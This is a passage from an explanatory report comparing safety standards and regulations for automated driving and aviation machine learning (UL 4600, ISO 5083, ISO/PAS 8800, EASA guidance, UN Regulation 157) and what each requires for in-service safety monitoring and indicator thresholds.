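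Because every SPI belongs to a claim, a developer who follows UL 4600 already has part of a monitoring strategy justification. But the standard leaves the hardest decisions open. According to an explanation from UL, it does not set pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that it gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not specify what the case must look like. The developer would have to set the specimen's limit of 4 false readings and argue for it.

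Manufacturers usually combine several standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complementary, on the grounds that the older car standards for hardware and software faults (ISO 26262) and functional shortcomings (ISO 21448) are insufficient for highly automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and covers both the assurance argument for an AI component and safety measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard.

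The European aviation regulator EASA sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper (second issue, dated March 2024), which is non-binding guidance for applicants. The paper addresses distribution shift more directly than the road standards do, because EASA expects the system to monitor whether both the range and the distribution of its inputs stay within the ODD. EASA also expects applicants to record data in service and use them for continuous safety assessment.

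UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has been in force since 2021 and is legally binding in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must have a process for monitoring safety-relevant incidents in the field and correcting the gaps they reveal. This makes lagging indicators compulsory, but a manufacturer could meet this requirement without explaining why it chose a particular monitor or threshold.
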